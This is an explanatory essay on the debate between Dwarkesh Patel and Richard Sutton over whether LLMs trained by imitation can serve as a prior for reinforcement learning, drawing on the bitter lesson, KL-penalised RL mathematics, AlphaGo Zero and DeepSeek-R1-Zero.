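# Dwarkesh Patel's essay on the Richard Sutton interview: LLMs, the bitter lesson and continual learning

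## What Sutton said and how Patel answered

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the computer scientist Richard Sutton disagree about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace LLMs, while Patel thinks LLMs can be the starting point for such systems. Patel interviewed Sutton for a little over an hour in Edmonton, Canada, for *Richard Sutton*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 26 September 2025. On 4 October he followed with an eleven-minute spoken essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), in which he restated Sutton's case as strongly as he could and then answered it.

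Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to more reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for that work. Patel reminds his listeners that he is not an AI researcher. In the interview, he presented the view held by most LLM researchers.

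### One model, from training to release

Most of the terms in the dispute can be explained by following one language model from the start of its training. The model begins as a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network processes text, mostly by human authors, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly to lower −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text much as a person might have. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce what a demonstrator did in each situation.

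Next the company gives the network mathematics problems with known answers. The network writes many attempts at each problem, some thousands of tokens long. A program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The known answer is the ground truth, a reliable check on whether an action was right. The network's rule for choosing its next token is its policy. RLVR starts from the policy learned in pretraining, which is called the prior.

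Then the company releases the model, and the weights stop changing. If a user points out a mistake, the model may avoid it for the rest of that conversation through in-context learning, because the correction is now part of its input. In a new conversation, the mistake can come back unless someone has saved a note for the model to read. A system with continual learning would keep the correction as a lasting change in what it can do.

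### Why the criticism caused a stir

Many of the people who build LLMs regarded Sutton as an authority for their approach because of his two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it, he reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in several fields. Chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features.

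Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computation they have now, in which case human knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, general methods that can use more computation (search and learning, in his account) overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton allowed that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other" but said that in practice they tend to. He closed by asking for agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that merely contain what people have discovered.

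A few days after the interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" had become "a bit of biblical text" among researchers at the leading LLM companies. He described colleagues asking whether an idea was "bitter lesson pilled", meaning whether it would improve automatically with more computation. They took for granted that LLMs were, but Sutton said in the interview that he was not so sure.

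The text supports both readings. LLMs are a learning method that scales with computation, which the essay recommends, but they are also a way of filling a system with human discoveries. Sutton made both points to Patel. He argued that if systems that learn from experience end up overtaking LLMs, it will be another instance of the bitter lesson. That conditional forecast is milder than the phrase "dead end", which Patel used in the episode's title and introduction but Sutton did not say in the conversation.

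He had been milder still in April. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divided recent AI into an era of simulation, when RL systems mastered games, an era of human data, which LLMs exemplify, and a coming era in which agents learn mostly from their own interactions. David Silver, Sutton's co-author, led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. The two expected the new agents to differ from LLMs in four respects:

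- They would live in one long stream of experience, where an LLM has short, separate conversations.
- They would act on the world and observe it through many channels besides dialogue with people.
- Their rewards would come from measured consequences. A health assistant would learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, where today an expert judges in advance whether its advice sounds good.
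- They would plan with a model of what their actions cause, and might reason in ways unlike human language.

Silver and Sutton also wrote that the transition may already have started, even for LLMs. Their example was AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had created over years, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker. Someone who had read only this paper would have expected Sutton to be fairly open to Patel's idea of starting from human data.

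### Sutton's case in the interview

Sutton began by saying that an LLM can predict what a person would say, whereas a world model would let it predict what will happen. Patel objected that an LLM can forecast a user's reply if asked. Sutton did not accept this as prediction "in the substantive sense", because nothing in the system changes when the forecast is wrong. Patel countered that next-token prediction meets this standard, since the model makes a prediction and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, what it should say, rather than the world's response. In the example above, the model learned from text how written solutions continue, but its weights don't change when it explains a step to a student and the student is still confused.

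Sutton's argument relied most on goals. He follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, predicting tokens isn't a goal because the predictions don't influence which tokens arrive, and without a goal no action is better than any other. He used the same argument to answer Patel's main question, whether pretraining could supply a good prior for later learning from experience. Sutton said that a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so there is no truth for a prior to be about.

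As a counterexample, Patel pointed to the LLMs that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and suggested that they had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that these models "are in some way given that goal". But he considers mathematics a special case, closer to planning, because the system starts with the rules and works out what follows, whereas it has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. His concession matters more than either man recognized at the time. The claim that LLMs have no goal fits a model straight out of pretraining, but it fits the same model much less well after RLVR. By then, as Karpathy noted, the leading laboratories were routinely applying RL to their pretrained models.

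Some of the disagreement came from vocabulary. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a long review on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Sutton for using words in ways that match neither their definitions nor common usage. One commenter there noticed that when Patel talked about intelligence he had scientists and engineers in mind, while Sutton was thinking of infants, which became clear only late in the conversation. Sutton also told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

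Instead of LLMs, Sutton wants an agent that lives in a continuous stream of sensation, action and reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Its knowledge consists of claims about what follows what in the stream and what its own actions will lead to, so it can test everything it knows against what happens next, for as long as it runs. The agent he described has four parts. A policy chooses actions, a perception component works out what situation the agent is in, and a value function estimates how well things are going. A transition model, which Sutton also calls a world model, predicts the consequences of the agent's actions.

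Patel wondered how such an agent could cope with a goal like building a company, where the reward may be ten years away. Sutton pointed to temporal-difference learning, the method he is best known for. Let *V*(*s*) be the agent's estimate of future reward from situation *s*. When it moves to a new situation *s*′ and receives reward *r*, the method computes an error

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

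where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. In the middle of a chess game *r* is zero. If the agent captures a piece, though, its estimate of winning goes up, δ is positive, and the move that led there gets reinforced at once, long before the game is over. Karpathy did not find this convincing as an account of how people build startups.

Sutton said the reward doesn't have to carry all the information, because most of what the agent learns goes into the transition model, which it learns from everything it senses. A new employee, for example, has to learn the preferences of particular clients and colleagues on the job, because the world is too big for anyone to have taught them in advance. In Sutton's scheme, this learning changes the weights. He and Silver had been less strict in April, when a footnote to their paper counted in-context adaptation as a legitimate way of learning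 from experience. By 2026 Sutton had settled on the stricter view. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company Sutton had founded with a former student, the host suggested that today's assistants do learn in context, and Sutton replied that "their weights never change."

Sutton's remaining complaint is about generalisation, the effect that training on one thing has on behaviour elsewhere. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he told Patel. The algorithm finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the algorithm favours those that carry over to new cases. As evidence, he cited catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old abilities when it trains on new material. Where LLMs do generalise well, he credits researchers who tinkered with them until they did.

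Patel replied that LLMs had progressed from simple sums to olympiad problems. Sutton said that nobody knows what these models had already been trained on, and that some problems may have only one solution, in which case finding it shows nothing about generalisation. This is a fair reason not to credit LLMs with generalising, but an equally good reason not to be confident that they fail to, and Sutton offered no experiment that would decide the matter. Karpathy, who sympathised with much of the interview, wrote that he did not follow this part.

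Sutton made an admission relevant to Patel's proposal when asked why researchers couldn't start with an LLM and add learning from experience. He said there is "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in practice it always has been, because people become attached to the human-knowledge approach and then lose to a more scalable one. He called the psychological part of this explanation speculation. This historical objection to using an LLM as a prior is separate from his objection about the nature of knowledge, and it leaves room for an exception.

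### Patel's reconstruction and reply

The introduction to the interview summarized Sutton's case that LLMs can't learn on the job, that doing so will take a new architecture, and that this architecture will make LLMs obsolete. Patel gives a fuller version in his essay of 4 October. He starts from the bitter lesson, which he reads as advice to find the techniques that make the most effective and scalable use of computation, and judges LLMs by it.

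LLMs do badly on several counts. Most of the computation that goes into an LLM is spent running it after release, when it learns nothing. Training is also wasteful, since it takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. All the learning depends on human data, which is hard to expand. Patel extends this point to RLVR, whose environments he calls "human furnished playgrounds" for skills people chose beforehand. Training produces "a model of what a human would say next" rather than a true world model, and he suggests that an LLM trained on everything up to 1900 would probably not come up with relativity. Perhaps most fundamentally, in his view, LLMs cannot learn on the job. An architecture that could would not need a special training phase.

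The points about world models and learning on the job are close to what Sutton said. The accounting of computation and the extension to RL environments are largely Patel's own, although Sutton's side later argued along the same lines. In the 2026 interview, Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, asked who would keep generating synthetic training data if all the engineers at the big labs went on vacation.

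Patel's reconstruction of Sutton's case left out the two arguments that Sutton had pressed hardest against LLMs themselves, one about goals and the other about gradient descent and generalisation. Without them, the case becomes mostly a complaint about efficiency, which is easier to answer because engineers can often make a process more efficient or add a missing part. Those fixes would not be enough for a system with no standard of right action. Omitting the argument about generalisation also affects Patel's own proposals. He hopes that LLMs might learn continually through further training on what they observe, but reports hearing from researchers that the most naive version "actually doesn't work very well". Poor generalisation of the kind Sutton described is one possible explanation.

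Patel replies that Sutton's categories are not mutually exclusive. He argues that imitation learning is continuous with RL (he calls it RL with an episode one token long) and complementary to it. A model of humans can serve as a prior from which a system learns about the world through ground truth, and he considers it a semantic question whether to call that prior a world model. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, he suggests that human data may be like fossil fuels, which will run out but without which industrial civilisation could not have reached solar panels. He also points out that AlphaGo learned from human games and still became superhuman, although its successor AlphaZero did better without them. Since LLMs already adapt within a conversation, Patel would not be surprised if some fairly simple addition came close to continual learning.

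Patel nonetheless grants that Sutton has found "genuine basic gaps" in LLMs: they lack continual learning, have very poor sample efficiency and rely on human data that will run out. He expects LLMs to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. He says the systems those LLMs go on to build will "almost certainly be based on Richard's vision".

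## Does the argument for imitation as a starting point hold?

Patel argues that imitation learning and RL are much the same kind of learning, and that a model trained by imitation is a good starting point for RL. A few lines of mathematics can check part of this. They support most of what he says about the starting point, but imitation and RL are less alike than he suggests.

### Next-token prediction as RL

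An episode in RL is one complete run of acting and collecting reward. Patel describes each episode in pretraining as lasting one token. The model guesses the next token and gets more reward for a better guess. He told Sutton that a child who tries out a word and gets it wrong is learning in a similar way.

Suppose the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next in the text. In the simplest RL version, the model samples a token and receives reward 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is *p*. Training shifts the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. This direction is the gradient, and by ordinary calculus

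∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*.

Pretraining raises log *p* instead, so it follows ∇log *p*. The two updates point the same way, as Patel's claim requires, but the pretraining update is 1/*p* times larger.

The factor 1/*p* arises because pretraining shows the model the right token, whereas in RL the model has to find it by sampling. At *p* = 0.001, the RL learner samples the right token about once in 1,000 tries, and in this simple version it learns nothing from the other 999. At the start of training, the network spreads its probability almost evenly, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would sample the right one about once in 100,000 tries.

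*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of a pretrained model on example answers. The derivation also applies to pretraining because both stages use the same loss, as *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes. Wu and colleagues considered the factor a defect because it makes the model change most in response to the tokens it gave the lowest probability. They multiplied each token's loss by *p*, which turns the update into the one-token RL update above.

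This worked very well on mathematics. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 15.9% on five sets of problems before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after the altered version. But on factual questions from real users, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while the altered version lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that their method reinforces what a model already tends to predict, which is little use if it hasn't learned the fact.

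Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found the same split in *Beyond Log Likelihood* when they compared training on *p* with training on log *p*. Training on *p* did better in mathematics, where two of their models already gave the tokens of the example solutions an average probability of about 0.8. It did worse on puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard characters, where the average was about 0.01. The two methods performed about equally on medical reasoning, where the average was about 0.5. A network at the start of pretraining also gives the tokens it is trained on very low probabilities, as the models did on the puzzles. The factor that Patel's comparison leaves out is therefore a good reason to begin with imitation, because RL would take far too long to find the same material by chance.

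Some researchers have put the comparison into practice by applying reinforcement learning to next-token prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model reasons in writing before it guesses the next token, makes several attempts, and is rewarded only for guesses that match the text. *RLP* (2025) instead rewards reasoning according to how much it raises the probability of the true next token, so the model can learn from a helpful thought even if it would still have guessed wrong.

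However it is rescaled, fine-tuning still differs from RL in that the model never sees the consequences of its own guesses. Suppose a training text reads "she turned left and reached the station" and the model expected "right". Training corrects the guess and continues with "and reached the station", as it would have whatever the model guessed, so the model never finds out where turning right would have led. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites fine-tuning in RL terms and points out that it is still teacher-forced.

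This is what Sutton's point about goals means in technical terms. He told Patel that a system has no goal if "it's just sitting there predicting and being happy with itself". He added that an LLM learns from examples of what it should do, which it will never meet in normal life. A large part of RL is working out which earlier actions led to a later reward, and a one-token episode contains only one action.

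RLVR restores some of it, since the model's early tokens shape the rest of its answer and the reward depends on the whole. But nothing outside the model responds while it writes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes RLVR with contextual bandits, simple RL problems in which the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward. According to the paper, a conversation would be harder because what happens next depends on the other person.

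### A prior without ground truth

Sutton also objected that pretraining cannot produce a prior, because a prior has to be about some truth, and without a goal there is none. He told Patel that people can supply prior knowledge in RL, because the right action there is the one that gets reward, so the agent can check what they supplied.

Patel answers that the check can come later. An unseen olympiad problem or a request for a working application tests the model against ground truth, and nobody yet knows how to train a model to pass such tests by RL from scratch. His answer is logically sound, because a learner can form a prior before having the ground truth needed to test it. For example, someone who has read cookbooks for years but never cooked has expectations about how long rice takes, and can start correcting them the first time they cook it.

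How much a prior matters depends on the RL method. In one widely used kind, developers reward the model for good answers and penalise it for moving away from its starting policy π₀. Its new policy π has to maximise

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved and β sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

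π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*.

Here *r*(*a*) is the reward for answer *a*, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rearranges the objective into β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy doesn't affect β log *Z*, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The result has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole course of action.

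Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is about 0.145, so that exp(1/β) is about 1,000. If the pretrained model is right 1% of the time, its correct answers get a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while its wrong answers keep their weight of 0.99. After training, the model is right 10/10.99 of the time, or about 91%. If its chance of being right had started at one in a billion, the same training would raise it to about one in a million.

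This supports Patel's view that a good prior is valuable, since the same reward makes one model competent and leaves the other useless. It also shows that a prior can keep a model from reaching ideas the prior makes very unlikely. In Patel's example of an LLM trained on everything up to 1900, if the text makes relativity a one-in-a-billion idea, a reward of this strength won't make it likely.

Weakening the penalty by lowering β from 0.145 to about 0.043 would raise the probability of even the one-in-a-billion answer to 91%, if training succeeded. The formula gives that end point but not a way to reach it. The model has to produce a correct answer before it can earn the reward, which at those odds takes about a billion attempts. In a mathematics experiment by Clay and colleagues, partial credit for intermediate steps made training work for a model that started with a small chance of success,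 but not for one whose chance they had first reduced to almost nothing.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study whether imitation can be expected to leave enough probability on good answers, a property they call coverage. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the method of drawing *N* answers and keeping the best. For RL, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage even though nobody trains for it directly. This result supports Patel's view better than any argument he gave himself.

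However, the argument holds only if the training text already covers the task reasonably well. A model that predicts text better also isn't always a better prior. On a task about paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that the fit to the data kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) has a simple example of imitation and RL together succeeding where imitation alone failed. The task was to tell whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. Some training examples gave just the answer, and a few worked it out at length. Next-token prediction on this mixture failed on new strings, but adding RL afterward succeeded. The formula suggests this was because imitation had left some probability on working the problem out, which RL could then raise.

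All of this applies to one family of methods. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. The prior then no longer affects what the best policy is, although it still determines which answers the model tries during training. Other methods use a different measure of distance, or leave the weights unchanged and discard bad outputs.

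The formula also doesn't require π₀ to be knowledge in Sutton's sense. A network with random weights could serve as π₀, though it would be a terrible prior. So the mathematics doesn't refute his view that a freshly pretrained model knows nothing. It does make the question less pressing, because RL only needs its starting policy to do the right thing often enough to be rewarded.

### What counts as a world model

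Sutton told Patel that LLMs mimic "things that have a model of the world: people". Patel grants that nobody trains LLMs specifically to model how their actions affect the world. But he uses them to learn about biology and history, and thinks they could not teach him so flexibly without a deep representation of the subject. He says that refusing to call this a "world model" defines the term by the process supposedly needed to build one and ignores what the system can do.

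Patel has a point. If a system reliably predicts what happens when someone heats a sealed jar, it matters little whether it learned this from experience or from books. One of Sutton's own examples of a transition model was Patel's idea of how to travel from California to Edmonton, and text contains plenty of that kind of knowledge.

The dispute is only partly about words, though. Text mostly records what people did and what followed, and people have reasons for what they do. Hospital notes might show that patients on the strongest drug die more often, because doctors give it to the sickest. A model that has learned to continue such notes will correctly predict more deaths after the drug, but concluding that the drug causes them would be a mistake. To find out whether it does, someone has to vary the treatment. An LLM can read about trials that people have run, but if nobody has run one, imitating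 the notes won't supply the answer.

Patel's case for LLMs as a starting point requires only that a model of humans helps a system begin learning from ground truth. He doesn't need to show that the model already understands the consequences of its actions, which is a much stronger claim.

### Fossil fuels, milk and seals

Patel uses analogies to argue that a stage can be useful even if it looks nothing like the goal. Sutskever's comparison of human data to fossil fuels is a fair answer to the complaint that the data will run out. It is a weaker answer to Sutton's worry that researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach, since coal and oil have been hard to give up in economies built around them.

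Patel also compares critics of pretraining to someone who tells a dairy worker to stop boiling milk because people will want to drink it cold. We know that boiling the milk is useful and that it will cool afterward. But critics dispute whether pretraining is similarly useful for an agent that learns from experience, so the comparison illustrates Patel's position without adding evidence for it.

Human culture is a more serious case because it actually happened. In the interview, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and process the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and no individual could reason all of this out. People worked out a method over many generations, and the young learn it by imitating their elders, perhaps with small adjustments. Sutton replied that he saw it the same way, but called it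 "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

So both men accept the example of the seal hunters but disagree about how much it matters. Patel wants to explain how people came to make semiconductors and reach the moon, which no other animal has done. Sutton prefers to start from what people share with other animals. He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of the movements to make. They may want to produce a sound they have heard, but they have to discover the actions that produce it. He conceded that school involves something like training, but dismissed it as an exception on which no one should base a theory, since squirrels learn all about their world without school.

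Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals do no supervised learning in the strict sense. They watch demonstrations, but nobody operates their muscles for them, and the closest example he can think of is holding a child's hand to guide a spoon. An LLM in pretraining, by contrast, receives the exact token it should have produced. Karpathy suggests that training would be closer to human learning if a model read a worked solution, then tried the problem itself and was rewarded for a correct answer, which is RL. By this standard, the apprentice hunter is also doing some RL, with a caught seal as the reward. Henrich's work shows that inherited knowledge is valuable, but not that copying token by token is a good way to inherit it.

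Culture helps Patel with the problem of ground truth. People were less likely to hand down methods of preparing seal that had poisoned someone, so what the elders teach has already been partly tested. So has much of what people have written, such as working computer programs and manuals that somebody followed. An LLM that imitates such text picks up the results of other people's trial and error. It also picks up rumours and mistakes, and imitation alone gives it no sure way to tell these from the tested results, which is a reason to add ground truth later, as Patel proposes.

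### The newborn zebra

Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about what animals start with. A zebra can run around the savannah after its mother within a few dozen minutes of its birth. If it started by twitching its muscles at random, like an RL policy with random weights, it "wouldn't get very far at all". Karpathy concludes that evolution encoded a powerful starting point in its DNA, and that much of what people call learning in animals is either maturation or fine-tuning on top of this. Developers can't run evolution again, but they have an enormous amount of text. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" and considers it one possible solution to the problem of starting cold.

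This weakens Sutton's squirrel as an example of learning from experience alone, but it doesn't show that human text is the right substitute for evolution. Evolution selected animals directly by whether they survived and reproduced, and it shaped their ability to learn as well as their early behaviour. Patel notes that evolution first produced agents that learn from reward, some of which can also imitate, whereas LLM developers begin with pure imitation and hope that enough RL will turn the result into a coherent agent with goals. He admits that this may not work.

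Karpathy later took the disagreement further, arguing that animals use RL only for tasks that don't involve intelligence, according to thezvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Sutton could hardly accept that, because he regards trial and error as one of the basic processes of animal learning.

Sutton does accept a different kind of starting point, a copy from an earlier digital mind. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world afresh, but a digital mind could do it once and pass a copy on to its successors. He expects this to matter much more than learning from people. The first of these minds would still need somewhere to start, and developers already have human text.

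## Does human data help or hold systems back?

Sutton argues against starting from human text largely on historical grounds. He told Patel that people who start from human knowledge "get their lunch eaten by the methods that are truly scalable". Khurram Javed, his co-founder, made a commercial version of the argument in the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. He expects any new approach to learning to do worse than LLMs before it does better, and thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to wait for it to improve.

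Most of the cases in "The Bitter Lesson" concern knowledge that engineers wrote into a program by hand, such as rules about chess positions or the vocal tract. LLMs get their knowledge from human examples, and so did several of the winning methods in Sutton's history. Statistical speech recognisers learned from recordings transcribed by people, and the neural networks that came to dominate computer vision learned from photographs labelled by people. These cases support Sutton's advice to rely on learning and computation, but they don't show that human examples hold a learner back. Go is the exception, because the program got better when researchers removed the human examples, and both men discuss it repeatedly for that reason.

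### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of human Go experts and then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it searched ahead through the moves its network rated as promising. In March 2016, a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program started from random weights and learned without any human games. Before each move, it simulates 1,600 continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then makes the network more likely to pick the moves the search found and better at predicting the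 winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest program until then, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Training started from | Elo rating |
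|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | random play | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is a poor test of human data because the two programs differed in many other ways. In a separate comparison, a newer network design added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online and achieved about three quarters of the Elo gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero. It's unclear how much of the remaining 327-point gap was due to the human games and how much to the hand-designed features.

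In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained one network only to predict expert moves and compared it with a network of the same design that learned by self-play. The network trained on expert moves was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours. This is strong evidence against imitation alone, but Patel proposes imitation followed by RL, which is how Master learned.

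The self-taught program also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then shifted toward variations nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human players are taught early on.

DeepMind's history counts against the claim that people get locked into using human data. The team that started from human games gave them up nineteen months after beating Lee Sedol, and no rival that relied less on human data had overtaken it. Silver and colleagues describe a change they had made to AlphaGo Lee's training as "an initial step" towards learning from nothing.

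### How much computation it took

Patel thinks that human data isn't harmful but stops helping much at sufficient scale. In his October essay, he added that AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, used much more computation than AlphaGo. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimate in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each took more than ten times as much computation to train as any earlier model. So Patel is right about the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, but Master also used an enormous amount of computation, and it learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero needed roughly twice as much computation as Master, which may partly explain why it beat Master 89–11.

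It was an unusually large amount for 2017. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much.

Silver and colleagues write that learning without human data takes "just a few more hours". That describes elapsed time and leaves out the computation needed to generate the games. In the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, that is about twelve years of play, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running many games at once. Obtaining human games would have taken far less computation. The computation needed to do without them later fell, as Sutton would expect. A guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast said in 2026 that the open-source program KataGo had cut the amount needed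 for a really strong Go program about 40-fold.

### Why Go is a special case

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it was given the exact rules of Go. It could work out the position after any move and score any finished game, so it could practise in a perfect simulator as much as its computing budget allowed. Nobody has a simulator like that for treating patients or running a company.

Go also lets an untrained network start learning immediately. One player wins even when both move at random, so an untrained network playing against itself wins about half its games. An untrained language model will almost never write a correct proof, so it faces the problem of coverage. AlphaGo Zero's success shows that a learner can do without human data when even very bad play produces wins.

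Sutton draws a similar boundary. He told Sequoia Capital that AI can handle Go because "we know the model", and that the field lacks a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. He said there were no instances of this at all, though he suspected someone would find a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is a good candidate. It had to learn to predict the consequences of its moves, and by planning with those predictions it matched AlphaZero at Go. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered itself. MuZero also had millions of simulated games to practise in, so it didn't have to learn in a world where mistakes take time and money.

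### Does RL take LLMs beyond their human data?

The nearest equivalent of AlphaGo Zero among language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied RLVR to a pretrained model without giving it worked solutions to imitate, and also rewarded it for setting out its reasoning in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. The model learned to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps without being shown how. But its writing mixed languages and was hard to read, so for the version it released, DeepSeek first trained the model on some readable examples.

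The "Zero" in the name of DeepSeek's model overstates how much it learned from scratch. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, while DeepSeek's model had already been trained on trillions of tokens, including many worked solutions. No laboratory has published a system that reached comparable ability in mathematics or programming by RL from random weights, so the evidence on this point favours Patel.

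R1-Zero's success raised the question of whether RL had taught the model anything new or had only made it better at using what it already knew. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The models trained by RL solved more problems than the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt, but the pretrained models solved more when each had hundreds. RL had made good solutions more likely, but it had also narrowed the range of solutions the models would try.

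Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) answered in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They periodically replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy, so that the model could keep moving away from where it began. The trained model succeeded on some kinds of puzzle where the original model failed however many attempts it had. The improvement was largest where the original model had been weakest. In mathematics, where the original was already strong, longer training sometimes narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

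The two results are compatible, because a short run of RL mostly sharpens abilities the model already has from pretraining, while a longer run on unfamiliar tasks can add new ones. Sutton could point out that the gains still depend on the starting model, since *ProRL* began with one that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger model. But if RL can push a model past the limits of its prior, the prior helps the model more than it limits it.

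### Relativity from old books

Patel's example of an LLM trained only on text up to 1900 is a good test of how far a system can get from human data. By then, much of the evidence for special relativity was already in print, including Maxwell's equations and the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. A model that worked out the theory from this evidence would have made a discovery that the people who wrote its training data had missed. General relativity would be harder. A year after using the thought experiment in his case for Sutton, Patel (2026) suggested in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* measuring progress by how fast an AI that has only seen text up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

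Historians have started to build such models for other purposes. In late 2025, a group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of old text, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. The 1913 version cannot identify Adolf Hitler, so the cut-off works. But these models were trained on a tiny fraction of the text used to train a leading LLM, so if they failed to discover relativity, that would be weak evidence about what a larger model could do.

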